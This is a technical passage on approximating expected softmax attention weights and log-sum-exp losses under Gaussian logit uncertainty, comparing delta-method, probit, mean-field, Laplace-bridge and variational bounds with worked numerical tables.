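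The variance of the weight needs little extra work. The slope of the logistic curve is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, so $E[\sigma^2] = E[\sigma] - E[\sigma']$, and the average slope is just the derivative of the average with respect to $m$. If $p$ is the estimated average and $c$ the chosen constant, this gives Daunizeau's formula

$$\mathrm{Var}(\sigma(D)) \approx p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c\,s^2}}\right).$$

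The table compares the methods at $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 4$.

| Method | Average weight | Error | Variance of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (numerical integration) | 0.7752 | | 0.062 |
| First-order delta (mean network) | 0.8808 | +0.1056 | 0.044 |
| Second-order delta | 0.7209 | −0.0543 | 0.095 |
| Probit, $c = \pi/8$ | 0.7768 | +0.0016 | 0.065 |
| Daunizeau, $c = 3/\pi^2$ | 0.7931 | +0.0179 | 0.054 |
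| Daunizeau, fitted $c = 0.368$ | 0.7811 | +0.0059 | 0.062 |

The probit formula's slope is accurate enough to use in Stein's lemma here. It gives an estimate of 0.108 for $E[a_1 a_2]$, whose exact value is 0.112. In the earlier example where a value has covariance 1 with the first logit, it gives an estimate of 0.885 for the average of $a_1 v$, whose exact value is 0.888.

However, $m = 2$ is a favourable case because $\pi/8 \approx 0.393$ is close to the best constant there. For small variances, comparison with the second-order delta method gives a best constant of $\tanh(m/2)/m$, which is 0.5 when $m$ is near zero, 0.381 at $m = 2$ and only 0.125 at $m = 8$. For variances that are very large compared with the mean, the best constant is exactly $\pi/8$.

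The relative error is largest for small weights. The probit formula can be checked against an exact value when the mean of the difference equals its variance $t$, because the second token's average weight is then $\tfrac12 e^{-t/2}$. At $t = 4$ the exact weight is 0.068 and the formula gives 0.076, which is 13% too high. At $t = 8$ it gives 0.019 instead of 0.009, and at $t = 16$ it is too high by a factor of 16. Daunizeau reports a relative error below 2% for the fitted constant over a wide range of means and variances. That figure is best read as a share of the full range from 0 to 1, because the error relative to a small weight can be far larger.

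### Why the Taylor expansion fails

The second-order delta estimate at $m = 2$ is $0.881 - 0.040\,s^2$. It falls linearly as the variance grows and turns negative once $s^2$ exceeds 22, although the exact average never drops below one half.

Adding terms doesn't fix this. At $s^2 = 4$ the fourth-order estimate, 0.762, is better than the second-order one, but the sixth-order estimate, 0.904, is worse than using no correction. The Taylor series of the logistic curve around $m$ converges only within a distance $\sqrt{m^2 + \pi^2}$, because $1 + e^{-x}$ is zero at the complex numbers $x = \pm i\pi$. For $m = 2$ this distance is 3.7. A Gaussian with standard deviation 2 falls further than that from its mean about 6% of the time, and there the terms of the series grow without limit. Every Gaussian has some probability beyond this distance, so the averaged series diverges for any positive variance,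 although the first few terms are still very accurate when the variance is small.

Daunizeau tested Taylor estimates for a softmax over three correlated logits, with variances up to about 100. The relative error reached about 50% at first order and 10,000% at second order, with some estimated weights as low as −80.

### The delta method for many tokens

The first derivatives of softmax, $a_i(1 - a_i)$ for a token's own logit and $-a_i a_j$ for another token's, together form its Jacobian matrix, and Daunizeau gives the second derivatives in matrix form too. The resulting estimates become easy to read if we let $a_i$ be the weights of the mean network and define $\bar{s} = \sum_j a_j s_j$, the average logit under those fixed weights. Write $V_i = \mathrm{Var}(s_i - \bar{s})$ for the variance of logit $i$ relative to that average. Then

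$$E[a_i] \approx a_i\left[1 + \tfrac12\Big(V_i - \sum_j a_j V_j\Big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(a_i) \approx a_i^2\, V_i.$$

A token gains weight on average if its logit varies more, relative to $\bar{s}$, than the logits of the tokens that already have most of the attention weight. The corrections sum to zero, so the estimated weights still sum to 1. But an estimate is negative when $V_i$ is more than 2 below the weighted average of the $V_j$.

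These formulas use the full covariance of the logits, and any variation that all logits share drops out of every $V_i$. When only the query varies, $s_i - \bar{s}$ is the scaled product of the query with $k_i - \bar{k}$, where $\bar{k}$ is the weighted average key. The formulas then need only the covariance of the query, so we don't have to store a covariance for each pair of tokens.

### The probit formula for many tokens

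The simplest extension divides each mean logit by its own probit factor and then applies softmax:

$$E[a_i] \approx \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_1/8}}, \ldots, \frac{\mu_n}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_n/8}}\right).$$

*Convolution of Gaussians and the Probit Integral*, a tutorial on these formulas, credits this rescaled-logit softmax to a 1998 thesis by Mark Gibbs. It lists the approximations behind the formula and notes that they "might be quite loose". Adding the same number to every logit does not change the true average weights, but it changes this formula's answer whenever the variances differ. If two tokens have the same mean logit, one with variance 0 and the other with variance 4, then by symmetry each gets half the attention on average. The formula gives the right answer when both means are 0, but when both are 5 it gives the zero-variance token 0.868.

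In *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, Lu, Ie and Sha avoid this defect by working with pairs. They start from the exact link between a token's weight and its two-way contests with each other token:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{2 - n + \sum_{j \neq i} 1/\sigma(s_i - s_j)}.$$

Their mean-field step replaces each $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$ by its average, as if these could be averaged separately. The probit formula for each contest then gives

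$$E[a_i] \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{1 + \pi V_{ij}/8}}\right)}.$$

Lu and colleagues offer three choices for $V_{ij}$: mf0 uses only $v_i$, mf1 uses $v_i + v_j$, and mf2 uses the true variance of $s_i - s_j$, which is $v_i + v_j - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$. Daunizeau had already proposed mf2, with the constant $3/\pi^2$. The estimates may not add up to 1, so Lu and colleagues divide them by their total. All three versions become exact as the variances go to zero.

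### The Laplace bridge

Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, approximate the whole distribution of the softmax output, from which the average follows. They use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ per entry, and the average of entry $i$ is $\alpha_i / \sum_j \alpha_j$. David MacKay had noticed in 1998 that a Dirichlet distribution looks nearly Gaussian when one expresses it in terms of logits. Fitting a Gaussian at its peak links the parameters of the two distributions, and running that link backwards gives the Laplace bridge:

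$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\left(1 - \frac{2}{n} + \frac{e^{\mu_i}}{n^2}\sum_j e^{-\mu_j}\right).$$

In tests on three Gaussians over three logits, Hobbhahn and colleagues needed between 750 and 10,000 samples to match the accuracy of the bridge. But they were comparing entire distributions, using a histogram of the samples to estimate each one. Estimating a single average takes far fewer samples.

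The bridge has a serious flaw as an estimate of the average. If all logits have the same variance, the factor $1/v_i$ cancels and the estimated averages do not depend on the variance. With two tokens, they then equal the weights of the mean network. With more tokens, the error can be much larger. For example, if 1,000 tokens have equal logit variances and one has a mean logit 10 above the rest, softmax at the mean gives that token 95.7% of the attention, and the true average approaches that figure as the variance shrinks. The bridge gives it 2.3%, however small the variance, because the term $1 - 2/n$ is close to 1 for every token and the 999 unlikely tokens together outweigh the likely one.

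The version published in 2022, *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, states in its abstract that the plain bridge "comes with certain limitations" and proposes a simple fix. In Mucsányi and colleagues' formulation, the fix rescales the logits according to their total variance. The result still doesn't approach the softmax weights as the variance shrinks, because the rescaled logits grow without limit and push the largest weight to 1. Researchers still use the bridge, for instance in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

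### What each formula keeps of the covariance

*Laplace Redux* (2021), a guide to a family of Bayesian deep learning methods, notes that the multi-class probit formula and the Laplace bridge both ignore the correlation between logits. This causes the most error when the logits share a large shift that should cancel. Suppose two tokens have mean logits 2 and 0, and both logits move up and down together with variance 100. Their difference is always 2, so the first token's weight is always 0.881. A formula that uses only the separate variances cannot account for this, and treats the two logits as extremely uncertain.

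The table applies each formula to this case and to the earlier example, in which the logits have variance 4 and correlation 0.5.

| Formula | What it uses of the logit covariance | Correlation 0.5 (exact 0.775) | Shared shift (exact 0.881) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order delta | Everything | 0.721 | 0.881 |
| Rescaled-logit softmax | Each logit's own variance | 0.777 | 0.578 |
| mf0 | The variance of the token in question | 0.777 | 0.578 |
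| mf1 | The variances of both tokens | 0.728 | 0.556 |
| mf2 | The variance of each difference | 0.777 | 0.881 |
| Plain Laplace bridge | Each logit's own variance | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Three of the good results are coincidental. The rescaled-logit softmax and mf0 agree with mf2 at a correlation of 0.5 because a single logit then has the same variance as the difference between logits. The plain bridge is correct for the shared shift only because equal variances never affect its output.

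The variance of an attention weight can go wrong even more badly. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, derive a first-order delta rule for softmax that treats the logits as independent:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i) \approx a_i^2\Big[(1 - a_i)^2 v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j^2 v_j\Big].$$

For the shared shift, this gives a variance of 2.2 for the first token's weight. The true variance is zero, and no quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25.

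The obvious remedy, mf2, needs the variance of the difference between every pair of logits. Lu and colleagues recommend mf0 and mf1 because the number of covariances grows as the square of the number of classes. A context of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs for each query in each head. A partial remedy that takes less computation is to subtract the average key from every key before calculating the variances. This leaves the attention weights unchanged and removes any shift that all the logits share. It does not help with correlations within a group of tokens, such as repeated copies of the same word.

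### Choosing a function that is easier to average

The classifiers that Mucsányi and colleagues built to avoid softmax use either $\Phi$ or the logistic curve in place of the exponential. With $\Phi$, the average of every numerator is exact, and the estimate is

$$E[a_i] \approx \frac{\Phi\big(\mu_i/\sqrt{1 + v_i}\big)}{\sum_j \Phi\big(\mu_j/\sqrt{1 + v_j}\big)}.$$

The remaining error comes from dividing one average by another, and it vanishes when the total of the numerators is constant. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which trains each numerator to approximate the probability of its class, so the total stays at about 1. For the logistic version, the paper proves an error bound with two parts. One comes from the probit approximation and does not grow with the number of classes, and the other is proportional to the variance of the total.

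The experiments use three sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes respectively. The Gaussian logits come from three existing Bayesian methods. The most direct test of accuracy compares each formula's class probabilities on ImageNet with the average of 10,000 samples. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree.

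| Output function and formula | Average divergence from the sampled average |
|---|---|
| $\Phi$, closed form | 0.0057 |
| Logistic, closed form | 0.0064 |
| Softmax, rescaled logits | 0.0330 |
| Softmax, Laplace bridge | 1.79 |

By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.033 guarantees only that the probability of any set of classes is off by at most 0.13 on average. An average divergence of 0.0057 lowers that bound to 0.05. The rows also come from networks with different output functions, so the four estimates are not of the same average.

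Calibration error measures the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet, the closed form for the logistic version had an error of 1.0%, against 1.5% with 1,000 samples. With softmax on CIFAR-10, the error was 1.2% for the rescaled-logit formula, 1.0% with 1,000 samples, and 59% for the Laplace bridge. Some of the new classifiers' advantage over softmax comes from the training loss. On ImageNet, the plain logistic network, without Gaussian logits, had a lower test loss than the plain softmax network (0.915 against 0.937).

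None of this carries over to a trained attention layer, whose queries and keys were trained with softmax. Replacing softmax with normalised $\Phi$ changes the network, so even a very accurate average for the new network is a poor estimate for the original. For fixed logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.881, while normalised $\Phi$ gives it 0.662. For logits of 12 and 10, softmax still gives 0.881, but $\Phi$ is practically 1 for both tokens, so each gets about half.

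Mucsányi and colleagues also tried keeping a softmax-trained classifier and dividing the average exponential by the average denominator. Performance fell because ordinary training doesn't keep the denominator steady, and it had grown into the billions. Adding a penalty to the loss can keep it near 1, but that again requires training a new network.

### From classes to tokens

Evidence from classifiers is a weak guide to attention, even when both use softmax. Lu and colleagues had no exact averages to compare with, so they judged their formulas by how well a classifier of handwritten digits performed. All three formulas scored 96.9 out of 100 at telling digits from unfamiliar images, while averaging 500 samples scored 96.2. Sampling converges to the exact average, so the formulas' higher score does not show that they are closer to it. Lu and colleagues suggest that sampling needed more draws,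 but a formula can also score higher because its errors happen to help with the task. The tie between mf0 and mf2 suggests only that covariance mattered little for this classifier.

The spread of the logits can also differ. In the simulated comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, the softmax logits had standard deviations of at most 0.5. Attention logits over varied inputs can easily have larger standard deviations. Bergna and colleagues work with transformers, but they kept the attention weights fixed instead of using their delta rule for attention, because the variances grew quickly from layer to layer.

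The number of entries matters most, because a transformer can spread its attention over thousands of tokens and small errors add up. Suppose one token has a fixed logit of 7.41 and 1,000 others have independent standard Gaussian logits. The sum of the others' exponentials barely varies, and the first token gets half of the attention on average. The mean network gives 0.622. The pairwise formula mf2 gives 0.347, even with the correct covariances. When paired with the first token alone, each of the other tokens should get a weight of 0.0010, but the probit formula gives it 0.0019. This error of 0.0009 is negligible for two tokens, but here it occurs 1,000 times. The second-order delta method, which did worse in the two-token example, gives 0.505.

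The mean-field step can fail too. Let one token have a Gaussian logit with mean 0 and variance 4.6, and let 100 others have logits fixed at 0. In a two-way softmax against any one of the others, the first token has an average weight of 1/2, so all three pairwise formulas estimate its average attention weight as $1/101$, or 0.0099. The exact average is 0.050, five times as much, because the two-way weights all depend on the same logit and so rise and fall together. The second-order delta estimate is 0.032.

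The exact figure comes from treating the 100 fixed tokens as a single competitor with logit $\ln 100 = 4.6$, which reduces the problem to two tokens. This works for any token in any softmax:

$$a_i = \sigma(s_i - L_i), \qquad L_i = \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j}.$$

Applying the probit formula once, to $s_i - L_i$, gives 0.060 in the last example and 0.500 in the one before. Both values are much closer to the true averages than those from the pairwise formulas. Using this approach in general requires the mean and variance of $s_i - L_i$. The average of the log-sum-exp $L_i$ has no exact formula either, but simple inequalities can bound it.

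## What do log-sum-exp bounds guarantee?

The previous method, which treats all of a token's competitors as one, requires the average of a log-sum-exp, $L = \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The same average determines how well a language model predicts text. Its last layer is a softmax that gives each possible next token a probability, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token. If $c$ is the correct token, then

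$$\text{loss} = -\log a_c = L - s_c, \qquad E[\text{loss}] = E[L] - E[s_c].$$

The mean logit is easy to calculate because the last layer before the softmax is linear, and subtracting it from any bound on $E[L]$ gives a bound on the average loss. In the running two-token example, where the logit difference has mean 2 and variance 4, the average loss on the first token is 0.356, and the simplest bounds place it between 0.127 and 0.693. The same bounds are less informative about average attention weights, and some of them hold only if the logits are Gaussian.

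### Two uses of Jensen's inequality

The average of a convex function, one that curves upwards, is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds because the function lies on or above its tangent at the mean. The inequality is reversed for a concave function.

The log-sum-exp is convex. Its matrix of second derivatives is the Jacobian of softmax, so its curvature in a direction $x$ is $\sum_i a_i x_i^2 - (\sum_i a_i x_i)^2$. This is the variance of the numbers $x_i$ when each has probability $a_i$, which is never negative. The logarithm itself is concave, so the average of $\log Z$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $Z$, and for Gaussian logits the average of $Z$ is exact. Together these give

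$$\log \sum_j e^{\mu_j} \;\le\; E[L] \;\le\; \log \sum_j e^{\mu_j + v_j/2}.$$

The lower bound is the mean network's value. If all logits have the same variance $v$, the two bounds are exactly $v/2$ apart, however many tokens there are.

Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, reach the upper bound from a straight line. They modelled the mixture of topics in each article of the journal *Science* as a softmax of Gaussian variables, and needed the average logarithm of each topic's share. The logarithm lies below all its tangents, so for any positive number $\zeta$,

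$$E[L] \le \frac{1}{\zeta}\sum_j e^{\mu_j + v_j/2} - 1 + \log \zeta.$$

The best choice of $\zeta$ is the average of $Z$, which turns the linear form into the Jensen bound. The linear form is convenient because it has a separate term for each logit when $\zeta$ is fixed.

### Where correlation enters

Neither Jensen bound includes the covariances between logits, although the true average depends on them. In the two-token example, the logits have means 2 and 0, variance 4 each, and correlation 0.5. The upper bound on the first token's average loss is $\log(e^4 + e^2) - 2 = 2.127$, about six times the true value.

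The remedy is to subtract the correct token's logit from every logit before applying the inequality. This leaves the loss unchanged but replaces the variances in the upper bound by variances of differences:

$$E[\text{loss}] \le \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\mu_j - \mu_c + \mathrm{Var}(s_j - s_c)/2}\Big).$$

In the example, the upper bound falls to $\log(1 + e^{-2+2}) = 0.693$. The lower bound stays at $\log(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$ because it uses only the means. The improvement is much larger when the logits share a large shift. With means 2 and 0 and a common shift of variance 100, the subtraction reduces the upper bound from 50.127 to 0.127, which is the exact value.

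Any weighted mixture of the logits can serve as the reference. Let $r = \sum_k w_k s_k$ with fixed weights $w_k$. Since $L = r + \log \sum_j e^{s_j - r}$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$E[L] \le \log \sum_j e^{\mu_j + \mathrm{Var}(s_j - r)/2}.$$

Setting all the weights to zero gives the original upper bound, and putting all the weight on token $c$ gives the bound after subtraction. The best weights lie in between. They satisfy a neat condition: each $w_j$ equals the share of the $j$th term in the sum, so one can find them by repeatedly computing a softmax. For independent logits the bound becomes

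$$E[L] \le \tfrac12 \sum_k w_k^2 v_k + \log \sum_j e^{\mu_j + (1 - 2w_j)v_j/2},$$

which is the "tilted" bound of Knowles and Minka, in *Non-conjugate Variational Message Passing for Multinomial and Binary Regression*. In the two-token example the best weights are 0.739 and 0.261, and the bound on the loss is 0.438.

The version for independent logits can fail when logits are correlated. In the example, it gives an upper bound of 0.859 whatever the correlation. This bound is valid but loose at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of −1, the true loss is 0.929, which exceeds it. The general formula avoids this problem and needs one variance for each token instead of one for each pair. When only the query varies, the covariance of the query is enough, as it was for the delta method.

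### Quadratic bounds

A second family of bounds replaces the log-sum-exp with a quadratic function that lies above it everywhere. The average of a quadratic depends only on the means and covariances of its inputs.

Böhning (1992), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm*, used a fixed limit on the curvature to speed up the fitting of classifiers, because a fixed matrix needs inverting only once. The limit has a short proof. The curvature in a direction $x$ is a variance of the numbers $x_i$ under some probabilities, and such a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. The sum $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the plain average, is at least half the squared range. So the curvature never exceeds half this sum. Expanding around the mean logits and using the limit in place of the true curvature gives

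$$E[L] \le \log \sum_j e^{\mu_j} + \tfrac14 \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the plain average of the logits. In the two-token example this adds 0.5 to the lower bound and gives 0.627. Böhning's bound accounts for every covariance, but it assumes the worst possible curvature everywhere, and the added term grows with the number of tokens.

For two tokens, a bound by Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan adapts its curvature to the input. For any positive $\xi$,

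$$\log(1 + e^x) \le \frac{x - \xi}{2} + \log(1 + e^{\xi}) + \lambda(\xi)\,(x^2 - \xi^2), \qquad \lambda(\xi) = \frac{\sigma(\xi) - \tfrac12}{2\xi}.$$

The best choice is $\xi^2 = E[x^2]$, which makes the last term zero on average. In the example, $x$ is the second logit minus the first, $\xi^2 = 8$, and the bound is 0.472.

Guillaume Bouchard extended this to many tokens in two steps. A product of terms $1 + e^{s_j - \alpha}$ is always larger than the sum of the exponentials $e^{s_j - \alpha}$, because multiplying it out produces that sum and other positive terms. Taking logarithms gives

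$$L \le \alpha + \sum_j \log(1 + e^{s_j - \alpha})$$

for any number $\alpha$. The second step applies the Jaakkola–Jordan bound to each term. The first step already loses accuracy when nothing is random: with logits fixed at 2 and 0, the best $\alpha$ gives a loss of 0.627, when the true loss is 0.127. Its advantage is that it grows slowly as the variance increases. Bouchard's bound is still in use, for instance in *Multi-class Seismic Building Damage Assessment from InSAR Imagery* (2025), which classifies earthquake damage from satellite radar images.

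### One-vs-each and series bounds

Titsias, in *One-vs-Each Approximation to Softmax for Scalable Estimation of Probabilities*, also replaces a sum by a product, but starts from the form of softmax that contains only differences from the correct token's logit:

$$a_c \;\ge\; \prod_{j \neq c} \sigma(s_c - s_j).$$

The average loss is at most the sum of the average losses in the two-way contests between $c$ and each other token. Each of these averages is a one-dimensional integral over the Gaussian difference $s_c - s_j$, so correlations between logits affect it through $\mathrm{Var}(s_c - s_j)$. The bound is exact for two tokens. For more tokens, it is tight when the correct token dominates and loose when the weights are spread out. For 1,001 tokens with equal fixed logits, the true loss is $\log 1001 = 6.9$ and the bound is $1000 \log 2 = 693$. Titsias shows that merging competitors into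 groups always tightens the bound, and merging all of them recovers the exact softmax.

The one-dimensional integrals themselves have very accurate bounds. Komodromos, Evangelou and Filippi (2024), in *Logistic Variational Bayes Revisited*, prove one that follows from splitting the function into two parts:

$$\log(1 + e^x) = \max(x, 0) + \log(1 + e^{-|x|}).$$

The ReLU formula gives the average of the first part exactly. The second part expands into the alternating series $y - y^2/2 + y^3/3 - \cdots$ with $y = e^{-|x|}$, and for Gaussian $x$ the average of each term can be computed exactly. Stopping after an odd number of terms gives an upper bound, and stopping after an even number gives a lower bound. In the example, the first three estimates are 0.399, 0.339 and 0.366, so three terms place the loss between 0.339 and 0.366. Komodromos and colleagues find that 23 terms keep the relative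 error below 1%. *Piecewise Bounds for Binary Latent Gaussian Models* (2011) also controls the error, by dividing the line into intervals with a separate linear or quadratic bound on each. The largest error goes to zero as pieces are added. Both methods are for two tokens, and they help with more tokens only through a bound such as one-vs-each.

### Which bound is tightest?

The table gives bounds on the average loss for the correct token, after subtracting that token's logit, except that the tilted bound subtracts its own best mixture. In the first two numeric columns, the difference between two logits is Gaussian with mean 2. In the last column, the correct token has a fixed logit of $\ln 1000 + \tfrac12 \approx 7.41$ and 1,000 other tokens have independent standard Gaussian logits, as in an earlier example.

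| Bound | Two tokens, variance 4 | Two tokens, variance 100 | 1,001 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average loss | 0.356 | 3.13 | 0.693 |
| Jensen, lower | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.474 |
| Jensen, upper | 0.693 | 48.0 | 0.693 |
| Tilted | 0.438 | 12.2 | 0.693 |
| Böhning | 0.627 | 12.6 | 250 |
| Jaakkola–Jordan | 0.472 | 4.10 | n/a |
| Bouchard | 1.03 | 4.78 | 24.2 |
| One-vs-each | 0.356 | 3.13 | 0.999 |
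| Series, three terms | 0.366 | 3.14 | n/a |

No bound for many tokens is best in every case. The Jensen upper bound grows in proportion to the variance, while the true loss grows only in proportion to the standard deviation, so at a variance of 100 the bound is 15 times the loss. With 1,000 independent competing logits of variance 1, the bound is almost exact because the sum of their exponentials barely varies. It becomes less accurate when the spread of the logits is large compared with the number of tokens.

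Published tests agree with most of this. Knowles and Minka compared the bounds on 100 random sets of independent Gaussian logits, estimating the true average from 100,000 samples. The Jensen and tilted bounds were extremely accurate for variances below 1 and became tighter as the number of classes grew. Bouchard's bound became looser with more classes and did best at high variance. The tests in Xerox's patent on Bouchard's method, *Clustering and classification employing softmax function including efficient bounds*, covered 2 to 1,000 classes and included correlated cases. The Jensen bound was again best at small variance and Bouchard's at large variance.

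Sources disagree about the accuracy of Böhning's bound. Knowles and Minka found it very loose under all conditions, and the patent calls its results poor in most cases. Khan, Bouchard and colleagues state in *Variational Bounds for Mixed-Data Factor Analysis* that Bouchard's bound tends to be less accurate than Böhning's. Both may be right, since in the table Böhning's bound is closer for two tokens at variance 4 and much worse in the other two columns. For attention over thousands of tokens, its error would usually be too large to be useful.

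Knowles and Minka also tested a second-order Taylor expansion of the log-sum-exp, which was accurate but is not a bound. In the two-token example it gives 0.337, which is closer to the true value than any of the bounds except one-vs-each and the series. There is little reason to prefer a bound if one only wants an estimate.

### From average loss to average weight

A bound on the average logarithm of a weight gives a bound on the average weight through one more use of Jensen's inequality. The exponential function is convex, so

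$$E[a_i] \ge e^{E[\log a_i]}.$$

In the two-token example, the first token's true average weight is 0.775. The exact average loss of 0.356 guarantees an average weight of at least 0.700, the tilted bound guarantees 0.645, and the Jensen upper bound only 0.5. Even the exact average loss gives an estimate 10% too low, because averaging the logarithm gives low weights more influence than averaging the weight itself. Daunizeau notes that $e^{E[\log a_i]}$ has a related bias for two tokens, in that the mean difference at which it reaches one half increases with the variance. At a variance of 4, this mean difference is about 0.9, whereas the true average weight reaches one half at a mean difference of 0, whatever the variance.

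The lower Jensen bound does not give an upper limit on the average weight. It corresponds to the mean network's weights, 0.881 for the first token and 0.119 for the second, but the second token's true average weight is higher, at 0.225. Because the weights add up to 1, a lower limit on one token's average weight gives an upper limit on the other's. The second token's average loss is 2.356, so its average weight is at least 0.095 and the first token's is at most 0.905. Knowing both average losses exactly therefore only narrows the first token's average weight to between 0.700 and 0.905.

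This matters for rare events, where one usually wants an upper limit on a small probability. Suppose the difference has mean 8 and variance 4. The exact average weight of the second token is 0.00231, but $e^{E[\log a_2]}$ is 0.00033, seven times too low, because a few inputs with unusually large weights contribute most of the average. A simpler bound is much better here. A weight $a_i$ can never exceed its ratio to another weight, $a_i/a_j = e^{s_i - s_j}$, so for Gaussian logits

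$$E[a_i] \le e^{\mu_i - \mu_j + \mathrm{Var}(s_i - s_j)/2}$$

for every other token $j$. This gives 0.00248, only 7% too high.

Since $\partial L/\partial s_i = a_i$, the derivative of $E[L]$ with respect to the mean of logit $i$ is exactly $E[a_i]$. But a bound on a function does not bound its slope, so differentiating a bound on $E[L]$ gives an estimate of $E[a_i]$ with no guarantee. Differentiating the original Jensen upper bound gives the ratio of averages, which was 0.989 in an earlier example where the true value was one half. Differentiating the tilted bound gives its best weights $w_i$, which are more sensible estimates. They give one half in that example and 0.739 in the running example, where the true value is 0.775.

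### How far the guarantee depends on the distribution

The lower Jensen bound holds for any distribution of the logits with the stated means. The Böhning, Jaakkola–Jordan and Bouchard bounds hold for any distribution with the stated means and covariances. The upper Jensen, tilted and series bounds use exact Gaussian averages of exponentials, so their formulas can fail when the logits are not Gaussian. The one-vs-each bound can fail for the same reason if its two-way losses are calculated with Gaussian formulas.

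Attention logits are products of queries and keys, and the exponential of such a product can have an infinite mean, as in the earlier single-coordinate example. The correct Jensen upper bound is then infinite too. Inserting the logit's mean and variance into the Gaussian formula still gives a finite number, but that number is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. A quadratic bound still applies in this case.

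Approximating the average of each exponential can also lose the guarantee. *Closed Form Variational Objectives For Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) applies the Jensen bound to a network's softmax output but replaces each average with a second-order expansion, $e^{\mu}(1 + v/2)$, and correctly calls the result approximate. In the two-token example, this replacement gives $\log(1 + 3e^{-2}) = 0.341$, which is not an upper bound because the loss is 0.356.

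The Jaakkola–Jordan value of 0.472 is the best possible upper bound given only that the difference has mean 2 and variance 4. A difference that equals 2.83 with probability 0.854 and −2.83 otherwise has this mean and variance, and its average loss is 0.472. The whole gap between 0.472 and 0.356 is due to the Gaussian assumption. Even the quadratic bounds require correct means and covariances, but inside a deep network these usually come from Gaussian closure in earlier layers.

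### Training on a bound

An upper bound on the loss can replace the loss in training, since reducing the bound far enough must reduce the loss. But the gap between them varies with the parameters, so the optimiser can lower the bound by moving to parameters where the gap is small rather than those that fit the data best.

A loose bound can lead to a wrong fit, but does not always, as an exact example from Titsias shows. Suppose a model only has to learn how often two classes occur, and one occurs 90% of the time. Minimising Bouchard's bound doubles the log-odds, so the fitted model gives that class a probability of 98.8%. Minimising the one-vs-each bound gives the correct 90%, and it recovers the true frequencies for any number of classes, although the bound itself can be far from the true loss.

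The bias can be severe when the logits are random. In *A Stick-Breaking Likelihood for Categorical Data Analysis with Latent Gaussian Models*, Khan, Mohamed and colleagues (2012) generated data from a softmax model with strongly correlated variables, then fitted the same model using the Blei–Lafferty and Böhning bounds. Neither fit reproduced the true distribution. A different model with a more accurate bound came much closer, even though the data had not been generated from it.

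Komodromos and colleagues found a similar effect in the two-class case. They computed intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using 1,000 observations, 25 predictors and an approximation that ignored correlations between parameters. In the median run, the intervals contained it 72% of the time with the Jaakkola–Jordan bound and 91% with the series bound. Intervals from sampling contained it 90% of the time, but sampling took about twelve times as long as the series bound.

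## When can the softmax denominator be treated as a constant?

If the softmax denominator $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ had the same value $c$ for every input, attention would be easy to average. Each weight would be $e^{s_i}/c$. For a coordinate $v$ of a value vector that is jointly Gaussian with the logits, this gives

$$E[a_i] = \frac{e^{\mu_i + \sigma_i^2/2}}{c}, \qquad E[a_i v] = E[a_i]\,\big(E[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(v, s_i)\big).$$

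The second formula keeps the first two terms of the exact result from Stein's lemma and drops only the last, which contains products of two attention weights. Treating the denominator as constant is also a milder approximation than treating the attention weights as constant, as Wieczorek and colleagues do, because the numerators still vary.

The denominator $Z$ adds up many terms, so it should vary less, relative to its size, than any one of them. How much less depends mainly on the spread of the logits. With 1,024 independent Gaussian logits, the standard deviation of $Z$ is 4% of its mean if the logits have standard deviation 1, and 281% if they have standard deviation 3.

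### The relative variance of the denominator

Suppose the $n$ logits are independent Gaussians with the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. (In this section $\sigma$ is a standard deviation again, not the logistic function.) The variance of each exponential is $e^{\sigma^2} - 1$ times the square of its mean. The sum of $n$ independent terms has $n$ times the mean and $n$ times the variance, so

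$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{E[Z]^2} = \frac{e^{\sigma^2} - 1}{n}.$$

With 1,024 tokens, the denominator's relative standard deviation is 4.1% at $\sigma = 1$, 23% at $\sigma = 2$ and 281% at $\sigma = 3$. A relative standard deviation of 5% requires about 690 tokens at $\sigma = 1$, 21,000 at $\sigma = 2$ and 3.2 million at $\sigma = 3$.

The effect on an attention weight is easiest to see for a token with a low, fixed logit, because its exponential hardly changes the denominator $Z$. The token's average weight is proportional to $E[1/Z]$, which the constant-denominator approximation replaces with $1/E[Z]$. For 1,024 tokens, the true average weight is higher than the approximation by 0.2% at $\sigma = 1$, 3.6% at $\sigma = 2$ and 39% at $\sigma = 3$.

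If the tokens have different mean logits, $1/n$ becomes $\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ are the attention weights of the mean network. A head that attends evenly to the last 100 tokens and ignores the rest has $\sum_j p_j^2 = 1/100$. At $\sigma = 1$ its denominator has a relative standard deviation of 13%, however long the text is.

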